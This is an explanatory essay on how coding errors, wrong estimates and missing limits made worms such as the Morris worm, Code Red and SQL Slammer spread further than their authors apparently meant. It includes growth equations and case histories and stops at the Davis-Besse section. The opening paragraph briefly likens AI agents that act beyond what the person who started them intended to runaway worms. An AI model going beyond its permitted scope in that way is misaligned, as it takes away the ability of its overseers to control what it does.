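# Programming errors that made self-propagating code spread beyond its authors' intent

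## How self-copying programs grow, and the kinds of error that let them go too far

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. Several worms have done far more harm than their authors seem to have wanted. SQL Slammer, a worm of January 2003, contained no code for damaging anything, yet *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights and failed cash machines among its effects. Such accidents tend to have mundane causes, such as a coding mistake, a bad guess about how fast the copies would multiply, or a missing limit. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps toward a goal, now raise the same worry because they can also go further than the person who started them intended.

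Judging how much of the harm an error caused requires knowing how the worm grows when it works properly and what its author was probably trying to do. The growth is easier to determine because it follows a simple equation.

### Worms, viruses and hosts

Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, defined worms and viruses in a way that is still useful. A worm runs by itself and can send a complete working copy of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs, so it usually needs somebody to open a file, which a worm does not. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that the distinction is not very sharp. Newspapers have often used "virus" for both.

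A program can be a worm without being hostile. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation*, used the name for programs that spread over idle office computers at Xerox to do useful work. They took it from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose in a network.

A host is a computer that a worm runs on or could run on. Most worms get in through a software flaw, such as a web server's mishandling of an overlong request, and only hosts with that flaw are vulnerable. The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as deleting files or attacking a website. Weaver and colleagues found that having no payload, or one that does not work, is by far the most common case. Such a worm can still do serious harm, because its copies use up processor time and its messages fill the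 network.

Many worms find new hosts by scanning. Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, which in the system these worms used is 32 binary digits long. That allows 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. A randomly scanning worm picks addresses from that range and sends a message to each. Nearly all the messages reach either no computer or one without the flaw the worm exploits, but the worm can send a great many.

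### The growth equation

Stuart Staniford, who ran a small security company, worked out the standard equation for worm growth the night after the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Staniford (2001) called it "late night, hasty math" in *Code-Red*, a message to a mailing list. The equation held up, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) published it in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

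Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts, and let a be the share of them that the worm has infected so far, a number between 0 and 1. Each infected host sends s scans a second to random addresses. A single scan has a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable host, so on average one infected host reaches this many vulnerable hosts each second:

K = s·N / 2^32

Some of those already carry the worm. Only the share 1−a is new, so each infected host adds K·(1−a) hosts a second. There are N·a infected hosts doing this at once. Multiplying the two and dividing by N gives the speed at which the infected share grows:

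da/dt = K·a·(1−a)

Suppose there are 120,000 vulnerable hosts and each infected host sends 10 scans a second. About one address in 36,000 then belongs to a vulnerable host, and each infected host sends 36,000 scans an hour, so K is almost exactly one per hour. For an outbreak that starts with one infected host, the equation gives the following results.

| Hours after release | Infected hosts | New infections per hour at that moment |
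|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 148 |
| 10 | 18,600 | 15,700 |
| 12 | 69,000 | 29,300 |
| 14 | 109,000 | 9,900 |
| 16 | 118,400 | 1,600 |

For the first several hours 1−a is so close to 1 that it has little effect, and the worm grows exponentially, in proportion to its own size, doubling about every 42 minutes. Nobody is likely to notice 148 infected hosts among 120,000. By the twelfth hour more than half of the successful hits fall on hosts that already carry the worm, and the curve then flattens because few hosts remain to infect. This S-shaped curve is called the logistic curve, and epidemiologists used it for diseases long before anyone applied it to software.

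The result depends on the copies searching different places. If every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, each new copy would only repeat the work of the first. Staniford pointed out that growth would then be slow and linear.

The curve fit Code Red well. Staniford and colleagues matched it to the scans arriving at one site and got K = 1.8 per hour. Weaver and colleagues put the number of infected machines at about 360,000, which together with that K implies a low rate of roughly six scans a second from each host. When the worm became active again on 1 August, K had dropped to about 0.7. The code had not changed, so the number of vulnerable hosts must have fallen, and Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had repaired more than half of them in the meantime.

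In the equation, K determines how quickly the worm spreads, but not how many hosts it eventually infects. Halving the scanning speed in the example moves the halfway point from about 12 hours to about 23, but the worm still infects all 120,000 hosts. A slower worm does less damage only if something else happens in the extra time, such as people installing patches.

The other concerns hits on hosts that are already infected. The equation gives the number of infected hosts, and Staniford and colleagues assumed that infecting the same host again adds nothing. At hour 14 in the example, though, the worm is hitting already infected hosts about 99,000 times an hour. These hits only waste traffic if the code rejects them, but if it accepts them, each one leaves another running copy on the same machine. The number of infected hosts has nearly stopped rising by then, while the number of copies is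 rising faster than ever, and it keeps growing exponentially if the extra copies also scan.

The equation is a first approximation. It applies an average K to every host, although *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) found that on average half of infected hosts never infect another, while a small number infect many. It also ignores how people and networks respond. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, by Zou, Gong and Towsley, added two corrections, one for the countermeasures of users and internet providers and one for the congestion that Code Red itself caused. Slammer followed the curve very closely until its own traffic congested the network, then abruptly departed from it. A forecast from the equation is therefore most reliable early on, when an author has the best chance of stopping a worm but the least sign that anything is wrong.

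### Four limits on a quiet worm

An author who wants a worm to spread without anybody noticing has to hold it back in four ways.

1. Few copies on each host. Every copy takes memory and processor time, and a machine with dozens of copies slows down until somebody investigates. The usual device is a reinfection check, which is code that tests whether a host already runs a copy.
2. A modest speed. A rate limit caps how fast the program sends messages or makes copies. Without one, the scans can fill the network connection of the whole site.
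3. Hosts that keep running. A crashed computer sends no scans, and it brings its owner to the keyboard.
4. A boundary or a stopping point. This can be a list of permitted networks, a maximum number of copies, an end date or a message that shuts every copy down.

The last of these is the most pressing, because in the equation only a shortage of new hosts ends the spread. Shoch and Hupp called controlling growth the biggest problem in managing their worms. They built in a special message that made every copy stop, and they ran a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set size. An end date is simpler but less dependable. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) describes one as the "safety valve" of Code Red II, a later worm unrelated to Code Red, whose author set it to stop on 1 October 2001. But a program reads the date from its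 host's clock, which may be wrong. Code Red was supposed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but hosts with wrong clocks kept it active until it could spread again in August.

Someone who writes a worm to jam a network will leave out the rate limit on purpose, so its absence is a programming error only if they wanted the worm to do something else.

### Coding error, wrong estimate, missing limit

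Suppose the invented worm's author wanted it to make 10 scans a second, pausing a tenth of a second between them.

A coding error makes a program do something its author didn't intend. Suppose the author writes a pause of 100, thinking of milliseconds, but the instruction counts in microseconds. Each host then sends 10,000 scans a second. K is a thousand times too large, and in theory the worm reaches half of all vulnerable hosts in about 42 seconds.

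When an estimate is wrong, the code does what the author wrote, but the author has misjudged its effect. Suppose the pause is correct but the author believes that only 12,000 hosts are vulnerable, a tenth of the real number. K is then ten times larger than expected. Ten hours after release, the author expects about three infected hosts and finds 18,600. The tenfold error in the estimate produces an error of several thousandfold in the result because the misjudged number is in an exponent. Programmers, like other people, have poor intuitions about this. The best-known example is the Morris worm of 1988, whose author let some duplicate copies through and, according to the Second Circuit in *United States v. Morris* (1991), underestimated how often this would happen.

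A missing limit is an omission rather than a wrong line or number in the code. The author never wrote a pause between scans, so each host sends them as fast as its connection allows. Slammer fits this category in the account by Weaver and colleagues, who call its great speed an inadvertent side effect of fitting the entire worm into one short message.

A wrong estimate and a missing limit can be hard to tell apart, since an author may leave out a limit after wrongly estimating that it isn't needed. A workable rule is to call the error a wrong estimate if the code contains a limit that was too loose, and a missing limit if the code contains none, whatever the author was thinking.

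An author who foresaw the harm and released the worm anyway was indifferent rather than mistaken, but the program may be identical, line for line, to one whose author foresaw nothing. Coding errors are the easiest faults to distinguish from indifference, because a mistaken line often clashes with the code around it. In the Morris worm, for example, Spafford found an instruction that stopped one process, although the surrounding code strongly suggested that the author meant to stop a group of them. A missing limit is the hardest fault to distinguish from indifference because it creates no such clash.

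### What counts as evidence of intent

An author's own account is less useful evidence of intent than one would hope, even when the author's identity is known. When Cornell University investigated its graduate student Robert Morris, its commission used telephone records and files from his computer account, according to Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*. But Morris declined an interview, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* reported that the commission could only speculate about his motive. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* includes one of the commission's guesses, that Morris may have had no explicit purpose at all. An author who does speak has a strong reason to describe the damage as an accident, particularly before a trial, so notes and early drafts from before the release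 are better evidence than later explanations.

Morris's conviction by a jury doesn't show that he intended the damage, because the Second Circuit held that the law required proof of intentional access to the computers but not of intent to cause damage.

Limits in the code are better evidence of intent, because they take effort to write and date from before the harm. Spafford argued that the mechanisms for limiting growth in the Morris worm pointed to "a lack of understanding rather than indifference". That seems right but incomplete, since an author who keeps the number of copies down may want to spare the machines, or may just want to avoid detection and stay on them longer. Spafford also became less confident. In his 1988 analysis, he called the worm "benign in intent", provided that only one version existed. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), written before the trial, he still noted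 that the worm had no destructive code, which would have been simple to add. But he also noted that it had no mechanism to halt its spread, and held that nobody could determine the real motive from the code and its effects.

Harm that defeats a program's purpose also suggests a mistake. If a worm hides its files and disguises its processes, but slows every machine so badly that administrators go looking for it, the slowdown was probably unintended, since few authors sabotage their own work. This evidence is strong when the purpose is clear from something other than the harm.

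Evidence of what an author intended is much weaker when nobody knows who wrote the worm, which is the usual situation. There are no statements from the author to consult. For Slammer, Moore and colleagues found no comments in the code, no claim of authorship and no trace of the first infected machine. Limits in the code can still be examined, so they are the best evidence left, but they may not be the author's own. Much of Slammer came from an attack program that somebody else had already published, and an author who copies code also copies its limits and gaps. The argument that a behavior must be an error because it defeats the worm's purpose is weakened most, because the purpose has to be inferred from the same program. Slammer scanned so aggressively that it slowed its own growth, which was a defect if the author wanted the widest possible spread but worked very well if the author wanted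 to jam the internet. Weaver and colleagues list motives for writing worms that range from curiosity and pride to extortion and war, and a worm with no payload fits several of them.

### Would a corrected version have done less harm?

Because a worm author's motive is often impossible to establish, it makes sense to judge an error's effect in a way that depends less on motive. This means comparing the harm the worm did with the harm it would have done if only the error had been fixed and everything else, including the release, the vulnerable hosts and the people responding, had stayed the same. The error explains the difference, and the rest of the harm comes from the decision to release a worm at all.

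In the hypothetical case of the mistaken pause, correcting the error cuts traffic at full spread from 1.2 billion scans a second to 1.2 million and gives administrators about half a day to react instead of less than a minute. If the damage came from clogged networks, the error caused nearly all of it. But if it came from having to clean 120,000 machines, the correction might have prevented little of it, because the slower worm would also infect all of them unless someone intervened.

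This test is harder to apply to a missing limit than to a coding error, which usually has one natural repair. A missing limit has many possible repairs, and a limit strict enough to stop the worm from doing anything would make the error appear to explain everything. The fair choice is the smallest change that gives the program the behavior its author probably wanted, though this brings back some guesswork about intent. Even a repaired worm does some harm, because it still breaks into computers and their owners can't know that it is otherwise harmless. In 1988, administrators feared that the Morris worm was secretly altering or destroying files while they searched for a cure. If the worm had been perfectly quiet, they would still have had to rule this out once they found it.

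Some worms would have done more harm without their bugs. Weaver and colleagues observe that a worm with a bug in its spreading code usually fails to spread, and Paxson, reviewing the worms known by 2005, described "botched propagation" as the norm. A worm that stops after infecting a few hosts is rarely named, so the famous cases involve errors that happened to leave the worm able to spread. Anyone who reasons from these cases alone will overestimate how often a mistake makes a worm worse.

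## Too many copies per machine: the Morris worm of 1988

Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released his worm from a computer at MIT on the evening of 2 November 1988. The reinfection check he had written into it failed within hours, and by the next morning administrators across the United States had machines so full of copies that nobody could use them. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

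According to the Second Circuit, Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak the network's security was by releasing a worm that would spread widely but take little computing time and attract no attention. Extra copies on a machine would have undermined that plan. This account comes from his trial, but the program's elaborate check for duplicates supports the view that he wanted to avoid them.

Only the compiled program was available at first, so several groups reconstructed readable code from it. Spafford, at Purdue, studied three of these versions. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reported the work of a team at MIT, and Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* used a version that a Berkeley group had reconstructed. The three accounts agree on nearly everything about the check, but they are not fully independent because the MIT and Berkeley groups swapped code during the crisis.

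### How the worm got in and where it went next

The worm ran on VAX and Sun-3 computers under the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. It could enter a machine in four ways. A debugging feature in sendmail, the usual mail program, let the sender of a message run commands on the receiving machine. The finger server, which answered queries about a machine's users, accepted overlong requests that overwrote part of its memory. Many machines also admitted users of certain other machines without a password. Finally, the worm guessed passwords, trying variations on the account name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the system's spelling dictionary. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) reports that some sites found this kind of guessing quickly broke over half their passwords.

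A 99-line program arrived first, whichever route the worm used to enter a machine. It fetched the rest of the worm and built a new copy there. Building the copy took processor time, even on machines of other makes where the finished worm could not run.

The worm deleted no files except its own, left nothing behind to go off later and made no special use of administrators' privileges.

The worm also did little random scanning. A copy looked first for gateways, which connect networks, and then for hosts named in files on the machine it occupied. Each copy kept a record of the hosts it had infected to avoid returning to them, and cleared that record after 12 hours. But a new copy did not inherit its parent's record, so it tried to infect its parent's machine and the machines its parent had just infected. The more closely a group of machines was connected, the more often they reinfected one another.

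Spafford's report contradicts itself on whether the worm attacked other machines on its own local network. He writes that every copy was likely to infect another local host on each pass through the main loop, and he gives this as one reason machines became overloaded. Elsewhere he finds that the routine for attacking local networks stopped as soon as it recognized a network as local, so it never infected anything. The bug is almost certainly real. Eichin and Rochlis found it too, as did Seeley, and the MIT team never saw an attack on a randomly generated address when they ran the worm under observation.

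Local machines did reinfect one another, however. The worm found their names in the files where each machine listed the others it trusted, and Seeley thought these files covered nearly all of them. At the MIT Statistics Center, the worm got in through a guest account with a weak password and spread to every host. Staff tried for some time to remove it, but their machines kept reinfecting each other. Spafford seems to have been right that local reinfection overloaded machines, but wrong about which routine was responsible.

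### The reinfection check

A new copy ran the check soon after it started, but only after trying to infect at least one other host.

1. The copy draws a random number. With a probability of 1 in 7 it skips all the remaining steps and keeps running. It also never answers later copies, so no later check can remove it.
2. Otherwise the copy tries to connect to a fixed port, a numbered channel, on its own machine. If an earlier copy is resident there, it may be listening on that port. If nothing answers, the new copy waits five seconds and tries to become the listener.
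3. If a resident copy answers, the two exchange fixed identifying numbers. This protects the worm against a dummy program that an administrator might put on the port. If the number is wrong, the new copy keeps running.
4. Each copy then sends the other a random number, and both add the two together. If the sum is even, the new copy sets an internal flag that tells it to quit. If the sum is odd, the resident copy sets its flag instead.
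5. The flagged copy quits only at the end of a round of work, and only once it has tried more than ten words from the built-in list against the machine's passwords. If the new copy is the one that stays, it tries to take over as listener.

Seeley reverses the odd and even cases, but each copy still has a 50% chance of staying. When every step works, each arrival causes one copy to quit, and the machine settles at one resident copy plus any still finishing their work.

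### Why it let so many copies through

The check could fail when several copies arrived at about the same time. Suppose three copies start on a clean machine within a few seconds. Each checks for a listener, finds none and tries to become one, but only one can hold the port. The other two stop taking part in the check after failing, although trying again would have solved the problem. The machine now has three copies, two of them permanent. Eichin and Rochlis found that this could happen when copies started within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, and sometimes further apart.

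Something similar could happen on a machine with a resident copy if several new copies were waiting to connect to it. If the resident copy was assigned the quit flag in its exchange with the first, it closed the port, which cut off the others, and they kept running.

More generally, Spafford found that any error during the check made a copy permanent, whether from a dropped connection, a wrong number or a late reply. Late replies were a particular problem because several steps of the exchange had a ten-second limit, which a busy machine could easily exceed.

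The resident copy was also slow to answer because it listened only during pauses in its other work. In each round it paused for 30 seconds and for two minutes, with some shorter pauses in between. Spafford noticed that the routine for simple password guesses never advanced the counter that should have made the copy stop and listen after every tenth account. The routine that worked through the spelling dictionary had no such pauses.

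Even a successful check took a long time to have any effect. Seeley calculated that a new copy that had just set its quit flag still had to run for at least seven rounds, which took at least 15.5 minutes, and would attack at least eight hosts in that time. But a resident copy that had already tried its ten words could quit at the end of its current round.

These flaws made one another worse. Each extra copy slowed the machine, and so did building each new arrival, which happened just before its check. On a slower machine, more exchanges ran past the time limit, and each one that did left another permanent copy, which slowed the machine further. The share of arrivals that escaped the check therefore rose with the load.

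### Wrong estimates and coding errors

Morris based the 1-in-7 rule on a wrong estimate of how often copies would reach a machine that already had one. According to the Second Circuit, he included the rule deliberately because he worried that administrators would program their machines to claim falsely that they already had a copy. Spafford had guessed the same reason from the code alone. The exchange of identifying numbers already gave some protection against a crude decoy, so the rule was a generous second line of defense.

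The delay before quitting also looks deliberate, because the code explicitly tests for the ten words. Spafford inferred from it that the author accepted several copies on a machine for a while to spread the infection further. Like the 1 in 7, the delay was too loose a limit.

The problem with simultaneous arrivals, the cut-off queue and the counter that never advanced all came from coding errors. Each error defeated a check that was otherwise carefully written. Eichin and Rochlis read the checking routines and ran them by hand on a test setup, and concluded that they let through multiple infections "probably more often than the designer intended".

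The rule that any error makes a copy permanent is reasonable when the error is a wrong identifying number, which suggests a decoy. But the code applies the same rule when a real copy on a slow machine replies late. Morris probably meant to protect the worm from decoys and did not think about slow machines.

The court's description of the check differs from the disassembled code. In the court's version, the worm queries a computer for an existing copy, then copies itself if the response is "no" and on every seventh "yes". In the code, the worm builds and starts a new copy on the target before that copy runs the check. The 1 in 7 is a random draw made before any query, so it also applies on clean machines.

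Under the court's version, six out of seven attempts on an infected machine would add almost no load. In the real worm, every successful delivery made the machine compile and run a program, and there was usually also a copy on the machine that took many minutes to exit. Anyone who knows the worm only from the court's opinion will therefore blame the number seven too much.

### How fast copies pile up

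A small model gives a rough idea of how far off the 1 in 7 was. Its rates are assumed because nobody measured the real ones.

Take a group of machines that all have the worm already, and let C be the total number of copies on them. Each copy delivers r new copies an hour to machines in the group. A share p of the new copies skip the check and stay. Each of the others leads to one departure, either its own or the resident copy's, so on balance it adds nothing. Restarting a machine clears it, and restarts remove a share d of all copies each hour. The number of copies then changes at this speed:

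dC/dt = (p·r − d)·C

The copies multiply exponentially if p·r is larger than d, and die out if it is smaller.

If r is 6, each copy makes one delivery every ten minutes. This is a modest assumption, because Seeley's figure of at least eight hosts attacked in about a quarter of an hour comes to some 30 attacks an hour, of which only one in five has to succeed. If each machine restarts once a week, d is 1/168 per hour. With p at 1/7, the growth rate is 6/7 − 1/168, or about 0.85 per hour, and the number of copies doubles every 49 minutes. If the machines keep working for eight hours, one copy becomes about 900 in that time.

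The number of copies would stay constant only if p equaled d/r, which is 1/1008. Even with a ratio of 1 in 70 instead of 1 in 7, the copies would double in less than nine hours.

According to the court, Morris expected shutdowns every week or two to keep copies from accumulating. By the same calculation, with p at 1/7 and weekly restarts, that works only if r is no more than 1/24, or one delivery per copy per day, so he must have assumed a rate that low. If the true rate was anywhere near six an hour, his assumption was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. In a Computerwoche article, the security expert Bellovin said that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right" on the worm's exponential growth.

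The formula leaves out the delay before a flagged copy quits. At six deliveries an hour, a flagged copy that stays for ten minutes delivers one more copy before it quits. If the average stay is longer than that, each departing copy more than replaces itself, and the number of copies grows even when p is zero. A newcomer stayed at least 15.5 minutes after setting its flag, while an older resident copy could leave within a few minutes, so the average was probably close to ten minutes on a healthy machine and longer on a slow one. Changing the 1 in 7 to 1 in 1,000 therefore might not have controlled the worm's growth unless flagged copies also quit at once.

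Each copy kept a record of the hosts it had infected and did not return to them until it cleared that record. In a small group of machines, an old copy would therefore run out of targets and its r would fall. But new copies started with empty records, and most copies on an overloaded machine were new.

### What happened at Utah

Seeley's chronology of the outbreak includes a timeline for the central machine of the University of Utah's computer science department, with details from Jeff Forys, who fought the worm there. The timeline follows the load average, the average number of jobs ready to run over the last minute. On an ordinary evening, the load was between 0.5 and 2. A load of 5 slowed the machine noticeably, and anything over 20 slowed it drastically.

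| Time (Pacific) | Minutes since infection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:49 p.m. | 0 | The worm infects the machine |
| 9:21 p.m. | 32 | Load reaches 5 |
| 9:41 p.m. | 52 | Load reaches 7 |
| 10:01 p.m. | 72 | Load reaches 16 |
| 10:06 p.m. | 77 | The machine hits its limit of 100 runnable processes and is unusable |
| 10:20 p.m. | 91 | Forys kills the copies |
| 10:41 p.m. | 112 | Load reaches 27 |
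| 10:49 p.m. | 120 | Forys shuts the machine down |
| 11:21 p.m. | 152 | Load reaches 37, although Forys keeps killing copies |

Between 9:21 and 10:01 the load rose from 5 to 16, doubling about every 24 minutes, twice as fast as in the model. With r still at 6, p would have to be about 0.29 to produce that rate, so errors in the check would have let through about as many copies as the 1 in 7 did. But a higher r or the delay before quitting would produce the same curve, and these causes can't be distinguished from the load figures alone. The load is also an imperfect count of copies, because it includes the work of building new arrivals and leaves out copies that are asleep.

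Forys cleared the machine at 10:20, but 21 minutes later the load was higher than before. A single leftover copy could hardly have caused that by multiplying at the earlier speed. Most of the new copies must have come from other machines, so clearing one did little good while the others were still infected. Seeley notes that the worm got into Utah's clusters of Sun workstations at around the time Forys was killing copies.

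Leftover files also indicate how often new copies arrived. When a build took more than 30 seconds, a bug kept the worm from removing its temporary files. One machine at Utah collected 86 sets of these files in five and a half hours, or about one every four minutes, counting only the slow builds.

The Utah machine seems to have been fairly typical. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais saw the extra processes on Wednesday night and took them for a runaway local program. The staff killed them, all seemed normal, and they went out for dinner. They later worked out that the worm was arriving by mail and cut the lab off from the network, because the worm was using so much computing power that losing the network was the smaller problem.

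### The figure of 6,000 machines

Most accounts of the worm say that it infected about 6,000 computers. The number goes back to a television interview at MIT on the Thursday evening, which Eichin and Rochlis describe. Two MIT staff members told a camera crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts, and estimated that the worm had infected about 10 percent of the 2,000 hosts at MIT. The 10 percent was "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, and others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

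By June 1989 the figure had reached a report to Congress. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), written for the US General Accounting Office, states that the worm "reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers". People tend to drop the "reportedly" when they repeat a number from a government report.

Even an exact count at MIT would have been a poor basis for estimating infections across the whole internet. The worm could infect only two makes of computer, so a site's share of infected machines depended heavily on what it had bought. Ohio State escaped entirely because the worm could not run on any of the machines it found there. MIT's large Project Athena had disabled the sendmail debugging feature, and none of its production servers was infected. At Stanford, by contrast, Paul Flaherty reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, which numbered about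 2,500. If that is right, Stanford alone would account for a large part of the 6,000, but this was a single early report, sent to a mailing list during the cleanup.

The true number of infected machines could be well above or below 6,000. Spafford wrote of thousands of machines and Seeley of "hundreds or thousands", and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

The total cost is also uncertain. The Second Circuit gives a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per installation, but calculating a total would require knowing how many installations there were and how the costs were distributed among them. Hoy and colleagues name lost computing and staff time as the main effects, and found no sign of permanent damage.

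Seeley lists further problems. Some machines crashed because the load exposed bugs that never showed up in normal use. Reboots ended long-running jobs. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they wiped every disk that had been online and let staff restore only verifiable data.

Some of the harm came from sites' efforts to defend themselves, as many turned off their mail or left the network, and important mail relays went down. Morris had realized that the worm was multiplying much faster than he expected and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, Sudduth posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The message sat for about 20 hours at a relay that was offline for most of the crisis, then took another six to reach MIT. By then the teams at MIT and Berkeley had found the same fixes themselves.

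### A deliberate spread and an accidental load

Spafford attributed the runaway copying to ignorance rather than indifference. But he found it clear from the code that the author had deliberately designed the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop, although it may have been released prematurely.

The failed check let copies build up on each machine, which made the worm faster and more conspicuous than Morris had planned. He wanted it on a great many machines, but the load from many copies on one machine alerted administrators. Extra copies also sped up the spread because each attacked other hosts in its own random order. Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine might spread the worm roughly in proportion to the number of copies on it.

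Seeley was less willing to call the load an accident, and suggested that the check may be "anemic by design", a compromise between spreading quickly and staying hidden. Copies that had set their quit flags still did a lot of work, and one in seven never took part in the check. Seeley's argument is convincing about the delay, and it shows that Morris tolerated duplicates to some extent. But it doesn't explain a load that made machines unusable in little over an hour, since an author making that compromise would have wanted the worm to stay hidden for longer than one evening.

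There is also evidence that Morris tested some of the worm but not the part that failed. Mail logs at Cornell show trials of the sendmail attack from 19 October onward, two weeks before the release. Spafford thought the code as a whole showed little or no sign of testing. It contains dead code, unchecked errors and a reference to a file that nothing else in the program uses. Eichin and Rochlis were astonished to find the author's own names for many routines still in the program, and took one of them as a hint that he had released it too early. A trial of the sendmail attack on one machine would have shown whether the worm could get in, but not how copies pile up on a dozen machines that keep reinfecting one another.

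If Morris had fixed only the check for other copies, each infected machine would have had about one copy, plus an occasional burst of work when a new one arrived. The fix would have needed almost every copy to run the check, flagged copies to quit at once, and failed exchanges to be retried. It would have prevented nearly all of the crashes and unusable machines, along with most of the lost computing time. The errors explain less of the lost staff time, because once anybody found the quieter worm, administrators would still have had to take it apart, close the holes it used, change passwords and check their files.

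A corrected version of the worm would also have gone unnoticed for longer. Somebody would probably have noticed it eventually, because the worm's connection attempts left odd messages in many machines' logs. But at the Media Lab, such messages had appeared every few days since late October without leading anyone to a worm. With days to spread and nobody looking for it, a corrected version might well have infected more machines than the one Morris released.

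## No limit on speed: SQL Slammer and Welchia

The Morris worm was detected because copies of it built up on each machine. SQL Slammer ran only one copy per machine. It took over part of Microsoft's SQL Server database program, and as Weaver and Ellis (2006) note in *White worms don't work*, the program never regained control, so it could not accept a second copy. A single copy could still overwhelm a network, because Slammer's code did not limit how fast it sent messages.

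Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003 (half past midnight in New York, early afternoon in Seoul). It infected computers running SQL Server 2000 or its desktop version, MSDE, which came bundled with many other products, so many people had it without knowing. In July 2002, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, David Litchfield, who found the flaw, guesses that nine out of ten SQL Servers still lacked the patch when Slammer appeared.

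### One packet and no reply

Most internet programs exchange data using TCP, a set of rules under which the sender first requests a connection and waits for an answer. SQL Server used a simpler system, UDP, to tell other computers how to connect to the database. A computer could request this information with a single packet of data, without first setting up a connection. Litchfield found that if the packet began with a certain byte, the server copied the rest into a fixed-size space in memory without checking whether it fit. A packet that was too long overwrote neighboring memory, and a carefully written one could make the server run code inside the packet.

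Slammer's code was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the address information that every packet carries, so the whole worm fitted into one packet. The same packet both tested an address and infected it. The code sent a copy of itself to a random address, then repeated the loop without pausing or checking whether the copy had had any effect.

Code Red was about ten times as large as Slammer and used TCP. It ran many threads, or parallel strands of a program, and each tried to connect to one address at a time and waited for a reply. Most addresses had no computer behind them, so the threads spent nearly all their time waiting. Running more threads speeds up the search, but each one takes memory and processor time, and an operating system can handle only so many.

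Network delay therefore limited Code Red's speed, while only the capacity of the host's connection limited Slammer's. Each Code Red host sent about six scans a second. Moore and colleagues estimate that Slammer hosts averaged about 4,000 in the early phase, and the fastest host they observed sent 26,000. That is 84 megabits a second, close to the limit of a 100-megabit connection.

### Ten minutes

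The number of hosts infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues. Code Red had taken 37 minutes to double. Slammer reached its full scanning rate of over 55 million scans a second across the internet in about three minutes, and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

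Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum because errors in Slammer's random-number generator kept some copies from scanning the monitored networks. An industry official quoted in the press put the figure at 160,000 or more but did not explain how he got it.

The growth equation reproduces the speed quite well. With 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts, each copy finds this many vulnerable hosts a second at the start:

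K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07

A population growing at that rate doubles every 0.693/K seconds, or about every 10 seconds. Doubling in the measured 8.5 seconds at the same scanning rate would require about 88,000 vulnerable hosts, which fits with the host count being only a minimum.

An infected host sending 4,000 scans a second, each in a 404-byte packet, generates 13 megabits of traffic a second. That could have filled eight T1 lines, the leased connections of about 1.5 megabits a second that many organizations used to reach the internet in 2003.

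The copies soon slowed one another down by competing for the same connections. If 75,000 hosts had each kept up the early average of 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The measured peak was 55 million, or about 730 per host. Even at that rate, the worm sent as many scans every 78 seconds as there are internet addresses.

After ten minutes, Slammer had almost nothing left to infect, but its copies kept scanning at full speed. Much of the damage came in the hours that followed.

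### What the traffic broke

Moore and colleagues attribute the large majority of disruptions to copies of the worm running inside the affected site. These copies filled the site's internet connection or crashed its network equipment. Every computer there then lost its connection, including those that didn't use SQL Server.

Routers and switches failed under the volume of data and the very large number of small packets. Almost every packet also went to an address the equipment had not seen before, which used up memory and processor time. Several switches in Berkeley's computer science department crashed. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003), an early survey of the damage, mentions a company where just two infected servers exhausted the firewall's memory. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, staff had patched every server the previous July, but unpatched desktop computers with MSDE still caused heavy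 congestion.

Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of Saturday, as Krebs (2003) reported in *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks*. Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights after the worm overwhelmed its online ticketing and check-in kiosks. The kiosks were working again by mid-afternoon, but the airline's website was down for most of Sunday and callers waited more than 140 minutes to make a reservation. South Korea lost almost all of its internet service. A monitoring company measured 20 percent packet loss at the height of the outbreak. Panko gives the normal rate as 1 percent and the rate for Code Red as 10 percent.

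Outside Seattle, the worm disrupted an emergency call center that served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments. The dispatchers worked with pencil and paper for hours, according to the Associated Press' *Internet Attack Rattles Assumptions*. Dacey's testimony to Congress that September, *Information Security* (2003), described the center as reportedly shut down. That seems too strong, because the dispatchers kept working and Moore and colleagues mention only the failure of the center's data-entry terminals.

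### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

Slammer also infected the computer network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the incident in an information notice to other plants, *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003).

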